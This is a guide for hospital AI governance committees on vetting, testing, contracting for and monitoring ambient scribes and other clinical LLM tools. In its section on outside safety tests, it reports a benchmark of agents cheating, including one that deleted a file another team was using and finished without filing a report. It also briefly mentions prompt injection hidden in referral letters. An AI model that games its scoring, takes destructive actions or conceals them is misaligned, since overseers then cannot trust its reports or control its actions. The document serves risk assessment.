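The form in CHAI's *Applied Model Card Template Only* (2024) starts with the release date and version. It has fields for the intended users, patients and workflow, for the settings and uses the vendor warns against, and for known risks and biases. Another is for "foundation models used in application, if applicable", which for a scribe means the LLM. In the part of the form reproduced in CHAI's *Applied Model Card Template*, the vendor describes its test data, explains how it validated the results and why it chose that method, and notes whether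 patients should give consent.

Each card describes a product in one health use, so a vendor that built both a scribe and a patient chatbot on the same LLM would need two cards. The completed example in CHAI's *Applied Model Card* is for Aidoc's software, which flags suspected brain bleeds on scans. Its results fit easily on a card, but the vendor of a scribe also has to explain what it counted as an error.

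Vendors fill in the model card themselves, and anyone can read the completed cards in CHAI's registry. Thirty-six organisations support the registry, including the scribe vendors Ambience and Nabla. Being on that list does not mean a vendor has completed a card for its product, so the committee should find the card, check that its version matches the product on offer, and ask for the test reports behind it. Small practices can use the AMA's *AI tool evaluation guide*, which explains model cards to physicians without a technical background but leaves each practice to decide how much risk to accept.

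### The federal source attributes and their repeal

For almost two years, a US rule has required similar information about some tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies EHR software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes. In 2021, 96% of hospitals had a certified EHR, according to ONC survey data in the Federal Register (2025).

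Since January 2025, makers of certified software that includes predictive decision support have had to give users 31 facts, which ONC calls source attributes, about each tool. They include who developed and paid for the tool, its intended and out-of-scope uses, its training and test data, and whether it uses data on patients' demographics or social circumstances. The software must show users a plain-language description on the screen or link to one, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024).

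Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the requirement applies when a tool comes as part of certified software. A separate scribe that the hospital buys and connects itself would therefore not be covered. Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* reports that ONC also dropped a proposal that would have made EHRs show clearly when another company's attributes were missing.

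Whether the rule covers an LLM depends on what the LLM does. The definition quoted on CHAI's model card page covers technology that supports decision-making with models that "derive relationships from training data" and produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. It doesn't mention language models, but an LLM learns from training data, so one that recommends a treatment seems to fit. A scribe that only writes up the visit probably doesn't, because it records decisions the doctor has already made. A tool that summarizes charts is harder to classify, since a doctor may well base a decision on the summary.

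ONC finalised the repeal on 26 October 2026, in a rule called HTI-5. From 28 December, makers of certified software will no longer have to provide the source attributes or apply risk management to their predictive tools. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and removed only 14, but it still dropped the attributes, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). The government expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion.

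According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal non-discrimination rule. At the proposal stage, ONC had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. A large majority of commenters opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the label's real readers were the hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. Their argument is better than ONC's, because a committee might read a label only once, before a purchase, and that reading would matter more than how often doctors open it. The FDA also doesn't review many of these tools.

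Some EHR companies may keep their labels anyway. In the proposed rule, ONC predicted that developers would keep another feature, a list of patients' implanted devices, after it was no longer required, because removing it would cost money and go against their customers' interests. That reasoning is weaker for a label, because a company has to revise it whenever the model changes and saves money by letting it lapse. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC also looks forward to AI products that combine health data standards with a newer standard for supplying information to LLMs. Hospitals may see more LLM tools connected to the EHR at the same time as they lose the right to a label for some of them.

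The list of attributes is still useful. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write all 31 into the purchase agreement and to require them again with every model update. DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* is a free template that includes them. Before 28 December, a hospital can also save copies of the labels its EHR still displays.

### System cards and outside safety tests

A model card for a scribe describes the finished product. A system card is a developer's longer report on a model it is releasing, covering how it tested the model, what safeguards it added and what problems it found. The system card for the model behind a scribe may describe faults that the scribe's vendor never looked for, such as a tendency to report a task as finished when it isn't. It can also show whether a newer version got worse at something. But the developer is reporting on its own model, and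 tests it without the vendor's prompts or the hospital's charts.

Outside tests let a committee compare models from different developers on the same tasks. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, covering 78 model releases and 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often an agent cheats, for example by tampering with the scoring instead of doing the task. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

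OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Rates also differed within Google's Gemini 4 family, from 8.0% for Neon to 18.6% for Hydrogen, so a committee can't look up the right result if the vendor says only that its agent runs on "Gemini 4".

These figures can't predict how a model will perform in a clinic. None of the tracker's nine risk areas is clinical, and a rate of 0.8% across 25 chosen scenarios doesn't mean that 0.8% of referrals would go wrong. The vendor may have blocked some shortcuts by limiting what the agent can do, or opened new ones with a careless prompt. For a scribe, cheating isn't the main worry, because a model can leave out an allergy without taking any shortcut. NIST, the US standards institute, likewise doesn't treat its own counts of cheating in agent tests as an absolute claim about any model. Its staff confirmed each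 case they reported but may have missed others.

The results are more useful when a hospital is considering an agent. If the agent will sort referrals and update records, a high cheating rate is a reason to ask what prevents it from marking a referral as handled when nobody has dealt with it. Gray Swan also has a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. This risk applies to referrals because the letters come from outside the hospital.

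### What to put in the contract

The vendor's answers describe the product on the day it gives them, and the contract has to cover what happens afterwards. When a vendor handles identifiable patient data, the hospital needs a business associate agreement under HIPAA. The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest going further in the data use agreement. It would:

- list the permitted uses of the data and prohibit all others
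- limit exports to the minimum needed
- ban attempts to re-identify patients
- bind outside companies to the same security and privacy rules
- let the hospital audit the vendor and impose penalties

They also suggest covering rights to the tool's outputs, to the hospital's own performance data and to any money made from the hospital's data. With a scribe, the doctors' corrections deserve a separate clause. The vendor can learn from them exactly where its product fails, so a hospital might let the vendor use them to fix errors but not sell them.

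Notice of version changes is probably the term that matters most to the committee, since some vendors now replace models without asking their customers. The Joint Commission and CHAI want clear channels between vendors and the people who monitor a tool, so that an update can prompt an unplanned check. A useful clause would require the vendor to say what is changing and supply its own test results for both versions. Hospitals would also like to stay on the old version until they have checked the new one. Vendors can fairly object that security fixes can't wait, that they can't run a different version for every customer, and that developers eventually retire old models. A reasonable compromise is same-day notice for urgent fixes and perhaps 30 days' notice for a planned model change.

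The contract should also expressly allow the hospital to test the product and publish the results. Otherwise a general confidentiality clause could prevent it from warning another hospital about a fault. The vendor may fairly see the results first and correct factual mistakes, but it should not be able to veto publication. The contract should also let the hospital share AI safety events, without identifying details, through independent bodies such as patient safety organisations, as the Joint Commission and CHAI encourage. If one hospital finds that a scribe leaves allergies out of its notes, the vendor should have to tell its other customers.

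An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. Hospital lawyers will look at the cap on the amount, but the committee can help them with the exclusions because its members know how staff use the tool. For example, an indemnity that excludes any output a clinician has reviewed would exclude nearly every note an AI scribe produces, since doctors are supposed to review them all.

Exit terms affect whether the committee can withdraw a tool in practice, because a hospital that still owes three years of fees may keep a scribe it no longer trusts. The contract should require the vendor to return the hospital's data in a usable format and confirm in writing that it and its subcontractors have deleted their copies. It should also let the hospital leave without a penalty if the vendor switches to a model that the committee won't accept.

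### Bargaining from a small hospital

CommonSpirit, with its 150 hospitals, could drop a scribe vendor over the use of patient data. A 25-bed hospital can make the same demand, but the vendor loses little by losing its business. If the scribe comes with the EHR, the hospital may have no comparable alternative. So the repeal of the source attributes will probably hurt small hospitals most. The old rule entitled every customer of a certified EHR to the same information without negotiating for it. Without that rule, small hospitals may be unable to get the information by contract, while large health systems still can.

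Small hospitals are more likely to get what a vendor has already given someone else. They can ask for the published model card, or for the hazard log if the vendor also sells in England. They can also buy through a purchasing group that negotiates for many hospitals. CHAI's eight playbooks, one of which covers managing outside companies, may also help. Together they form the framework for a voluntary certification that the Joint Commission planned to offer in 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Coalition for Health AI unveils governance playbooks for responsible AI adoption*. If many hospitals seek certification, vendors will get similar questions from all of them, and a small hospital's request will seem less unusual.

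Sometimes the vendor of an AI scribe won't change its standard contract. The committee can still limit the scribe to a few clinics, leave new features off and sign for one year instead of five. But if the vendor won't say which companies receive the recordings, even a small hospital should refuse to sign, because with those limits it still wouldn't know where its patients' conversations had gone.

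## Testing the tool on the institution's own cases

A vendor's documents describe how a tool performed elsewhere, so the hospital has to test whether it works with its own patients, records and staff. Hospitals that test predictive AI usually start with past cases, go on to a silent run and a limited pilot, and sometimes finish with a controlled comparison. *Corticosteroids in septic shock*, a review of a drug treatment that also covers decision software, describes much the same order. It also names reporting guidelines for the later steps, such as DECIDE-AI for early live use and CONSORT-AI for trials. An ambient scribe can go through the same stages, but at each one somebody has to read the notes to count the errors.

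### From past cases to a controlled comparison

A test on past cases is cheap and can't harm a patient. For a sepsis alert, the hospital runs the model on last year's records and checks which patients it would have flagged. Testing a scribe requires recordings of visits, which most hospitals don't have, so they have to record some with patients' consent or hire actors. Actors can mumble a drug name or play a relative who interrupts, but a scripted visit is still tidier than most real ones.

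Good results on past cases may not hold on live ones. A record retrieved a year later can include a diagnosis entered after the doctor's decision. At Stanford, researchers silently ran 12 models that predicted laboratory results when clinicians clicked certain buttons in the electronic health record. *DEPLOYR*, their paper on the system, argues that silent runs are necessary because performance on live cases differed from the earlier estimates.

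In a silent run of a scribe, the doctor writes the note as usual while the scribe drafts another that stays hidden. Reviewers later compare the draft with the recording. They can also check it against the doctor's note, but doctors leave things out too. A silent run can uncover lost audio, an outdated medication list or a group of patients whose speech the software handles badly. It can't show whether doctors would notice the mistakes, since they never see the drafts.

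A limited pilot shows how a small group of doctors uses the tool's drafts in real visits, and what else they use the tool for. But pilots mostly attract volunteers, who tend to be keener and more careful than the colleagues who will get the tool later.

In a controlled comparison, a hospital gives the tool to some doctors, ideally chosen at random, and not to others over the same period. Without this comparison, a hospital that sees doctors spend less time on notes after adopting an AI scribe can't tell whether the scribe helped or the clinics were just quieter that month.

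Few published studies reach the later stages of testing. *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026) reviewed 78 studies of LLMs. Only nine tested the models in real clinical use, while 52 used benchmarks or past data and 17 simulated the workflow. Research on fairness in the older predictive models has the same gap. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of ways to reduce bias, published up to November 2022. Most reported success, but none had tested its method in live care. A committee that wants evidence from a silent run or a pilot will usually have to produce it itself.

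### What Duke, Stanford and FAIR-AI ask for

Duke Health's programme, Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight, was following 52 algorithms in 2022, according to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*. Duke Health applies the programme to tools it buys as well as tools it builds. Gadhoumi and colleagues, most of them from Duke, describe four phases: development, silent evaluation, effectiveness evaluation with a subset of users, and general deployment.

 

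Duke Health's draft checklists for fast-track reviews show what evidence the team behind a tool might bring to the checkpoints between phases. At the *Impact Potential Checkpoint* (2024), the team presents a validation on past cases and defines the "baseline truth" it compared the output with. The *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024) calls for results on prospective data and for clinicians to check the tool on a small, representative group of patients, for example by reviewing charts. The team also assesses the likely effect of hallucinations (statements the model made up), plans monitoring and sets criteria for updating or retiring the tool. Once the tool is in use, the *Sustained Impact Checkpoint* (2024) calls for a current report on its performance, clinical impact and adoption.

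These checklists suit a scribe better than most checklists do, because they include hallucinations and chart review. But the readiness checklist sets no minimum size for a "small" group, so a team could follow it with 20 charts or with 500.

Stanford Health Care's method is called FURM, for fair, useful and reliable models. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) divides it into three stages. In stage 1, staff assess whether the tool is worth having. They define the problem, project the costs, interview the people affected about ethical concerns, and simulate the workflow to estimate the benefit. The simulation accounts for how much work staff can absorb. If a model finds patients with blocked leg arteries but the vascular clinic has no free appointments, a more accurate model won't help them.

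In Stage 2, the team plans the technical work, including a protocol for testing the model on historical data, and names the people who will own the tool and its budget. In Stage 3, the team plans a silent deployment followed by a "loud" one. During the silent deployment, staff check that the model handles inputs properly, that inputs and outputs match expectations from the historical data, and that neither drifts over time. In the loud deployment, clinicians act on the output for a set period while the team measures the effect on patients, operations and staff behaviour. The team may assign the tool at random.

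Stanford Health Care's *Enhancing Patient Care With AI* tells patients that every new AI tool goes through a FURM assessment before adoption, but the assessment isn't always complete. When Stanford wanted GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages, Callahan and colleagues reviewed only part of the project, focusing on ethics, so that it could move to a pilot. They decided it didn't need a usefulness estimate. An estimate might have been worth doing, because *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) reports that a pilot of similar drafts elsewhere did not measurably reduce workload.

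*A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)* (Wells, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework from Advocate Health, a large health system in the southeastern and midwestern United States. The framework focuses mostly on deciding which tools need close review. A data scientist begins with ten screening questions, and a worrying answer to any of them leads to an in-depth review. One high-risk answer in that review makes the whole tool high-risk and sends it to the governance committee, which can let it proceed under high-risk conditions, restrict it to a pilot or research study, or stop it.

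Local validation is one of the in-depth questions. A hospital can skip it if there is substantial evidence from elsewhere, or if the developer's data and setting are so similar to its own that a local check would add nothing. Wells and colleagues give radiology images as an example. A scribe would rarely qualify for this exemption, because accents, note templates and medication lists differ between hospitals. The scribe would probably go to the committee anyway, since the questions also treat recording people as high-risk.

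| Stage | Duke's checkpoints | Stanford's FURM | FAIR-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Validation against a defined baseline truth | A test protocol run on historical data | Evidence of development, validation and outside performance |
| Silent run | Live data, with no alerts to clinicians | Checks of inputs, outputs and drift | No separate stage in the review questions |
| Limited pilot | Use by a subset of staff | "Loud" deployment for a set period | One of the committee's three possible decisions |
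| Controlled comparison | Performance and adoption against the existing standard | Random assignment is possible | Possible as a research study |

All three frameworks grew out of work on predictive models. Wells and colleagues concede that reviewers often can't apply the usual validation standards to generative AI and may have to rely on expert reading and user feedback. Raths reports in *Duke Researchers Offer Frameworks for Evaluating Large-Language Models* that Duke researchers have since published two frameworks for evaluating language models before and after deployment.

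### Scoring a generated note

Ferreira and Rosa conclude that automatic scores such as BLEU and ROUGE are poor guides to clinical correctness or potential harm. These common scores are very inexpensive to run, but they count only the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference text. If a scribe turns "no chest pain" into "chest pain", the score barely drops because only one word is missing.

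Clinicians therefore read the notes and score them with a rubric, a written guide to what counts as good or bad. Many rubrics use a scale of one to five for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. These ratings help to compare two scribes, but an average can hide a dangerous note among many polished ones. For an approval decision, it is more useful to count errors by class:

| Class of error | Example | How a reviewer can find it |
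|---|---|---|
| Invention | The note describes a foot examination that never took place | Look for each statement in the recording |
| Omission | The note leaves out a penicillin allergy | List the important facts from the recording before reading the draft |
| Wrong person | The mother's diabetes becomes the patient's | Check who was speaking, and about whom |
| Altered fact | A dose of 5 mg becomes 50 mg | Compare every number, drug name and "no" |

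Reviewers also have to judge how serious each error is. University Hospital Bonn counted an error as critical if it "could have adverse clinical consequences if used without correction" (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026, *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology*). This is a good working definition because it doesn't depend on whether the doctor caught the error.

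Reviewers also need rules for classifying errors. At Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, a physician reported that an AI assistant had invented a statement that a patient was being considered for palliative care. Nothing in the record mentioned this, but the doctors were considering it. Whether a reviewer would call the statement an invention depends on whether they compare it with the record or with the patient's real situation. For a scribe, the recording is the better standard, because a tool that guesses correctly in one case may guess wrongly in another.

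Two clinicians should score at least some of the notes separately, to show whether they are applying the same rules. Percentage agreement is misleading when errors are rare. If each clinician flags five notes out of 100 as seriously wrong, but they flag entirely different ones, they still agree on 90. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, here 90.5%. The result is slightly below zero, so the clinicians agree no better than if they had flagged notes at random. They would need to discuss examples, rewrite the rules and score a fresh batch, with a third clinician to settle any remaining disagreements.

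A second language model can also judge the drafts. It receives the transcript, the draft and the rubric, and returns a score or a list of errors. It can check thousands of notes in the time a clinician takes to read a few. But researchers have found that judge models tend to favour longer texts and texts from their own model family, and that changing the order of two texts can change the verdict. A padded note may therefore score higher than a short, accurate one. Without the audio, a judge model also can't detect a drug name that the speech recogniser got wrong.

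The hospital can reduce some of these problems by choosing a judge from a different developer and running each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time. It also needs to test the judge. Clinicians could take 50 sound notes, delete an allergy from some and change a dose in others, and see how many planted errors the judge finds. If the judge finds most of them, it can help choose which notes people read first. It shouldn't clear notes on its own, because the errors it misses may be the ones the scribe's model tends to make.

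The right measures depend on what the tool does. For software that answers clinical questions, CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* includes checks on whether the answers match specialty guidelines and whether readers can verify the cited sources.

### An invented example: 300 notes without a serious error

The hospital in this example and its results are invented. The hospital wants to give an ambient scribe to all its outpatient doctors, who would use it to produce 20,000 notes a month. The committee adopts Bonn's definition of a critical error and draws 300 visits at random from a pilot, 30 of them with an interpreter. Reviewers listen to each recording and compare it with the scribe's draft before any corrections by the doctor. They find no critical errors.

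If the test finds no serious errors, the committee can still work out how high the true error rate could be. If the scribe gets a proportion *p* of its notes seriously wrong, the chance of seeing no such error in *n* notes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. For 300 notes, this gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, a test of 300 notes would find no serious errors less than 5% of the time.

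At 20,000 notes a month, a rate of 1% means 200 seriously wrong drafts. The scribe's true rate may be much lower, but if it were 0.5%, or 100 wrong drafts a month, reviewers checking 300 notes would still find no serious errors about 22% of the time. To lower the upper bound to 0.1%, which still allows 20 seriously wrong drafts a month, they would have to read about 3,000 notes without finding a serious error.

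The result is much weaker for patients who need an interpreter. None of their 30 notes had a serious error, which puts the upper bound on the rate of serious errors at about 10%. If interpreters attend a tenth of all visits, as in the sample, up to 200 of the 2,000 notes from these visits each month could be seriously wrong. The scribe might handle these visits well, but 30 notes are too few to show it.

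In a study of a scribe called Hyperscribe, reviewing each note took 18 minutes. At that rate, 300 notes would take 90 hours, and 3,000 would take 900 hours, or about half a year of one person's working time. A second reader would double the hours.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only four out of five, the bound rises from 1% to 1.25%, or 250 notes a month. It assumes a representative sample too, but 300 notes from ten enthusiastic doctors are less informative than 300 from a hundred ordinary ones. Because the reviewers found no serious errors, the hospital has learned nothing about how well its doctors correct them. It could test this in training by giving doctors drafts with planted mistakes.

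The committee could reasonably refuse to go further, but a clean test is encouraging and the doctors want relief from paperwork. Approving the scribe for everyone would mean relying on those doctors to catch as many as 200 serious errors a month. The committee instead grants a conditional approval on these terms:

- **Volume:** no more than 2,000 notes a month, so that a 1% error rate would produce about 20 seriously wrong drafts instead of 200.
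- **Patients:** adults seen in English without an interpreter. Visits with an interpreter stay in a silent run until reviewers have checked another 270 of them, for a total of 300.
- **Functions:** draft notes only, with the order and billing features switched off.
- **Doctor's check:** the doctor who saw the patient reads and signs the draft the same day.
- **Further review:** reviewers check 100 randomly chosen notes a month, which takes about 30 hours.
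- **Stopping rule:** one serious error in the sample goes to the committee within a week, and a second suspends the scribe until the vendor has explained both.
- **Version:** the approval covers the model, prompts and templates that the hospital tested. If any of them changes, the hospital runs its saved recordings again and the count of clean notes starts from zero.
- **End date:** the approval lapses after six months unless the committee renews it.

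If the version stays the same and the next 600 notes are clean, the hospital will have 870 clean notes from visits without an interpreter. The upper bound on the rate of seriously wrong drafts for those visits will then be about 0.35%, or roughly 60 a month at full volume. With that estimate, the committee may decide that the risk is acceptable when doctors read every draft, or it may keep the cap and continue reviewing.

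The committee should set the pass mark before the test. *AEGIS*, a scheme for predictive medical AI, uses thresholds to choose between approval, conditional approval, clinical review and rejection. In a test on sepsis models, performance drift between sites led to conditional approval. A committee reviewing an AI scribe can set similar thresholds for error counts.

### What two hospitals accepted

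Saint-Luc built its assistant into the Epic record system. The assistant runs the open-weight model Qwen3-235B on the hospital's own servers and answers questions from the patient's chart and the medical literature. Before it went live, the hospital showed it to physicians for one hour in a test environment, and they suggested final changes. The hospital also completed a data protection assessment and notified the Belgian regulator of the tool as an in-house medical device.

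In addition to the demonstration, 28 senior physicians from nine specialties used the assistant with real patients for a month before the hospital offered it to everyone. Eighteen used it daily and five gave up after a first try. Griot and colleagues classified a quarter of the 482 conversations as requests for a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms. A committee that had approved the tool only for finding information in charts would want to know that physicians were also using it to help with diagnosis.

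The pilot is much less informative about errors. Physicians could rate 815 answers but rated only 47, 25 favourably and 22 unfavourably. Omission was the most common reason for a bad rating. Nobody checked the other 768 answers systematically, so there may have been more hallucinations than the one reported. The favourable ratings weren't reliable either. One came with a comment that the assistant had transcribed a surgical procedure incorrectly from a letter. The test was also limited because the physicians had the complete system, with outside documents, only in the last week.

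Saint-Luc then opened the assistant to physicians, nurses and students, and 1,028 people used it over five months. Griot and colleagues studied whether it was feasible and whether staff would use it, and they say they didn't measure patients' outcomes. They answered both questions well, but their study isn't evidence of a low error rate.

Bonn's pilot ran for one week in July 2025. Twenty-two radiologists, 17 of them still in training, used the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 on the hospital's own servers. They chose from ten ready-made prompts for tasks such as translating a report, correcting its language or drafting its conclusion. Afterwards they reported in a survey whether they had seen no critical errors, one, or several in each task.

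Participants reported no critical errors in six of the ten tasks. Drafting conclusions had the worst results. Of the 16 people who tried it, one reported a single critical error and two reported several. Two of the 18 who used the model to correct or improve a report's content also saw at least one. Nowak and colleagues conclude that the model is safer when it reworks existing text than when it produces new content. A committee could set its conditions accordingly, allowing translation and language correction while it tests drafted conclusions further.

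But the survey counted users who reported errors, so it couldn't show how often the outputs were wrong. The three out of 16 who reported errors could have seen three bad conclusions in 20, or many more in several hundred. The survey also relied on busy radiologists, mostly trainees, noticing errors and remembering them at the end of the week. A task that only five people tried, such as structuring CT reports, had hardly been tested.

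The same infrastructure now serves a hospital with more than 10,000 employees. Some conditions of Bonn's approval protect staff and patients but make later checks harder. The data protection officer limited chat storage to 30 days, and the works council, which represents employees, agreed on the condition that the hospital not collect usage statistics to monitor staff. Reviewers studying errors would need to sample chats within those 30 days and keep the results separate from staff records.

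Both hospitals did more than many others by running a pilot and publishing the results, including the unflattering ones. Their tools were optional, and a doctor could check the answers. But neither hospital could calculate an upper bound like the invented hospital's, because neither drew a random sample and checked every output in it. They could have done this without a longer pilot. Reviewers at Saint-Luc could have checked a random 100 of the 815 answers against the charts, and Bonn could have done the same with a sample of its drafted conclusions.

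### What randomised trials have measured

Six of the 78 studies that Ferreira and Rosa reviewed were controlled trials. Ambient scribes have been easier to study this way than most LLM tools, because a hospital can give licences to some doctors and make others wait. Teams at UCLA and the University of Wisconsin published randomised trials of scribes in 2025. Both teams looked mainly at doctors' working lives, including burnout and time spent on notes. Neither set out to measure how often a note was dangerously wrong.

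Griot and colleagues describe a larger study without random assignment, a rollout of AI scribes to more than 7,000 physicians at Kaiser Permanente. The scribes saved an estimated 15,700 hours, or about a minute of record-keeping per visit. Griot and colleagues also cite a simulation in which a scribe produced better notes and shortened visits by 26%. They knew of no study that had measured how scribes affect patients' outcomes.

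Rare errors are hard to study in a trial because detecting them reliably takes so many notes. Suppose doctors working alone make a serious error in 0.5% of notes and a scribe makes one in 1%. A trial would need about 4,700 notes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Reviewers would also need recordings of the visits without a scribe to find what the doctors omitted. At 18 minutes a note, the reading alone would take about 2,800 hours.

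A single hospital is unlikely to pay for that, though several could share the work if they used the same product and version. Measuring how long doctors spend on notes is much easier. A hospital that can afford licences for only half its doctors can assign them by lottery and compare the two groups using logs that the record system already keeps.

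## Watching the tool after approval and withdrawing it

A committee approves a tool on the evidence available at the time. Later, the vendor may replace the model, clinics may use the tool for other kinds of patients, and the manager who requested it may leave. *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), recommends that the team behind each tool submit a monitoring plan before launch. That is a good time to ask, because a sponsor is more likely to agree to the extra work while still seeking approval.

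### What to settle before launch

Joyce and colleagues found that often no one is clearly accountable for an individual tool. Under their plan, each tool has one owner who knows the clinical work and another who knows the technology. A vendor's product still needs a technology owner inside the hospital, and some health systems give that role to someone in IT. A separate governance team oversees the owners, and the hospital names a new owner when one changes jobs. The plan also covers how to pause the tool and how staff will work without it.

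For the invented hospital that capped its scribe at 2,000 notes a month, the plan might look like this:

| Item | Plan for the scribe |
|---|---|
| Clinical owner | The medical director of outpatient care, who answers for how doctors use the drafts |
| Technology owner | A named IT analyst, who follows the vendor's updates and keeps the test recordings |
| Measures | Serious errors in 100 random drafts a month, errors that remain in the signed notes, and reports from staff and patients |
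| Thresholds | One serious error in the sample goes to the committee, and a second suspends the scribe |
| Review dates | Monthly for the owners; after three and six months for the committee |
| Reporting route | An "AI involved" box on the incident form that staff already use |
| Off switch | Either owner or the senior doctor on call, at any hour and without a meeting |
| Fallback | Doctors write their own notes and see fewer patients per clinic for the first week |

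The committee should know how large a decline its thresholds can detect. If an update raised the rate of serious errors to 2%, a month's sample of 100 notes would contain at least one serious error about 87% of the time and two or more, enough to suspend the scribe, about 60% of the time. If the rate rose only to 0.5%, the sample would contain none about 61% of the time. A sample of this size will usually reveal a large decline, but a small one can go unnoticed for months.

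The error count also depends on the scoring rules. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. Language models proposed possible errors in the 565 notes, and other model runs then tried to refute each one. On a sample of these candidates, Fox and colleagues replaced the strict instruction for refuting errors with a lenient one and changed nothing else. The share that survived rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. A hospital that rewrites its scoring guide mid-year could therefore record many more errors even though the scribe hasn't changed. An update to a judge model could have the same effect. The hospital can check for this by rescoring a batch of old notes whenever it changes the guide, the reviewers or the judge.

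For lower-risk tools, Joyce and colleagues would accept simple user feedback, such as a thumbs-down button, with periodic reviews. Complaints can give an early warning, but a lack of them is weak evidence of quality. At Saint-Luc in Brussels, physicians left most of the assistant's answers unrated.

### When the version changes

The hypothetical hospital's 300 clean notes put an upper bound on the error rate of one combination of model, prompts and templates. If the vendor replaces the model, that bound no longer applies. The new version may well be better, but the hospital has no evidence of its own that it is.

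The hospital may not know that the tool has changed. Fox and colleagues could not get a version identifier from any of the three scribes they audited, so they could label the notes only by date. A contract can require notice of changes, but the committee still needs a way to measure what each change does.

Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, did this for Hyperscribe, a scribe that turns a conversation into structured chart entries. Canvas Medical, which makes both Hyperscribe and the EHR it runs in, funded the study, and its staff led it.

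The test set had 823 cases, 736 from real visits by 168 patients and 87 synthetic. Twenty clinicians wrote the scoring guides, two working separately on each case. Each read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five drafts, and picked the best and the worst. They then listed what a correct draft should contain and gave more weight to clinically important items. A language model applied each guide three times to the best and worst drafts, and the study kept the guide only if the best draft's lowest score was higher than the worst draft's highest.

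Seven versions of Hyperscribe then each wrote ten drafts per case, five with OpenAI's models and five with Anthropic's. The language model scored all of these drafts, about 57,000 in total. A quarter of each version's scores fell below the lower quartile in the last column:

| Version | Main change | Median score | Lower quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| 2 | New prompts and guardrails | 83.9% | 50.7% |
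| 3 | More structured data format | 83.6% | 50.0% |
| 4 | Detection by section of the note | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| 5 | Latest versions of the underlying models | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| 6 | Smaller models for simpler steps | 94.8% | 81.0% |
| 7 | Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% |

Three rounds of engineering by Canvas changed the median score by less than a point. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic then raised it by about 11 points. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models improved quality more than prompts or data formats did. Quality could also drop because of a model update that the scribe's vendor didn't make. A hospital without a test set might discover the drop only from errors in its own charts.

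Canvas had an interest in showing improvement, and some of the clinicians who wrote scoring guides were also co-authors. The score measures how much of the desired content a draft contains, so a median of 94.7% doesn't mean that 94.7% of notes were safe. The standard deviation fell only from 33 points at baseline to 28 after the model update, so some drafts must still have scored very badly. The comparison between versions is more convincing than any single score because every version was tested on the same cases with the same scoring guides.

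The clinicians spent 919 hours over five months, including training. After that, generating and scoring the drafts cost about $3,600 in computing for each version. A hospital could copy the method on a smaller scale. Clinicians took about 18 minutes per guide, so writing guides for 100 saved recordings would take about 30 hours, and the hospital could reuse them for every update. The hospital would need a vendor willing to run the recordings through the new version before release. Clinicians should also read some of the new drafts themselves, because a scoring guide covers only what its writer thought to include.

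### Reporting errors and reviewing cases

Patients and their families are often the first to notice harm, but Joyce and colleagues point out that they rarely see the AI tools behind their care. A patient in London discovered an error in his record because he was invited to a diabetic screening. Nolan (2025) reports in Fortune that an AI-generated summary had falsely given him diabetes and suspected heart disease, and made up a hospital address. NHS officials called it a one-off human error. In August 2026, Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found that AI scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*).

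Duke Health has added an AI flag to the safety reporting system that its staff already used. When someone flags an event, a clinician and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual safety review, along with the tool's two owners. They record the cause, severity and repair, including for near misses. Complaints that aren't about safety, such as those about a clumsy screen, go into a separate repository. Dashboards show trends by tool and location. The flag adds almost no work for the person reporting, but they still have to realise that an AI tool played a part.

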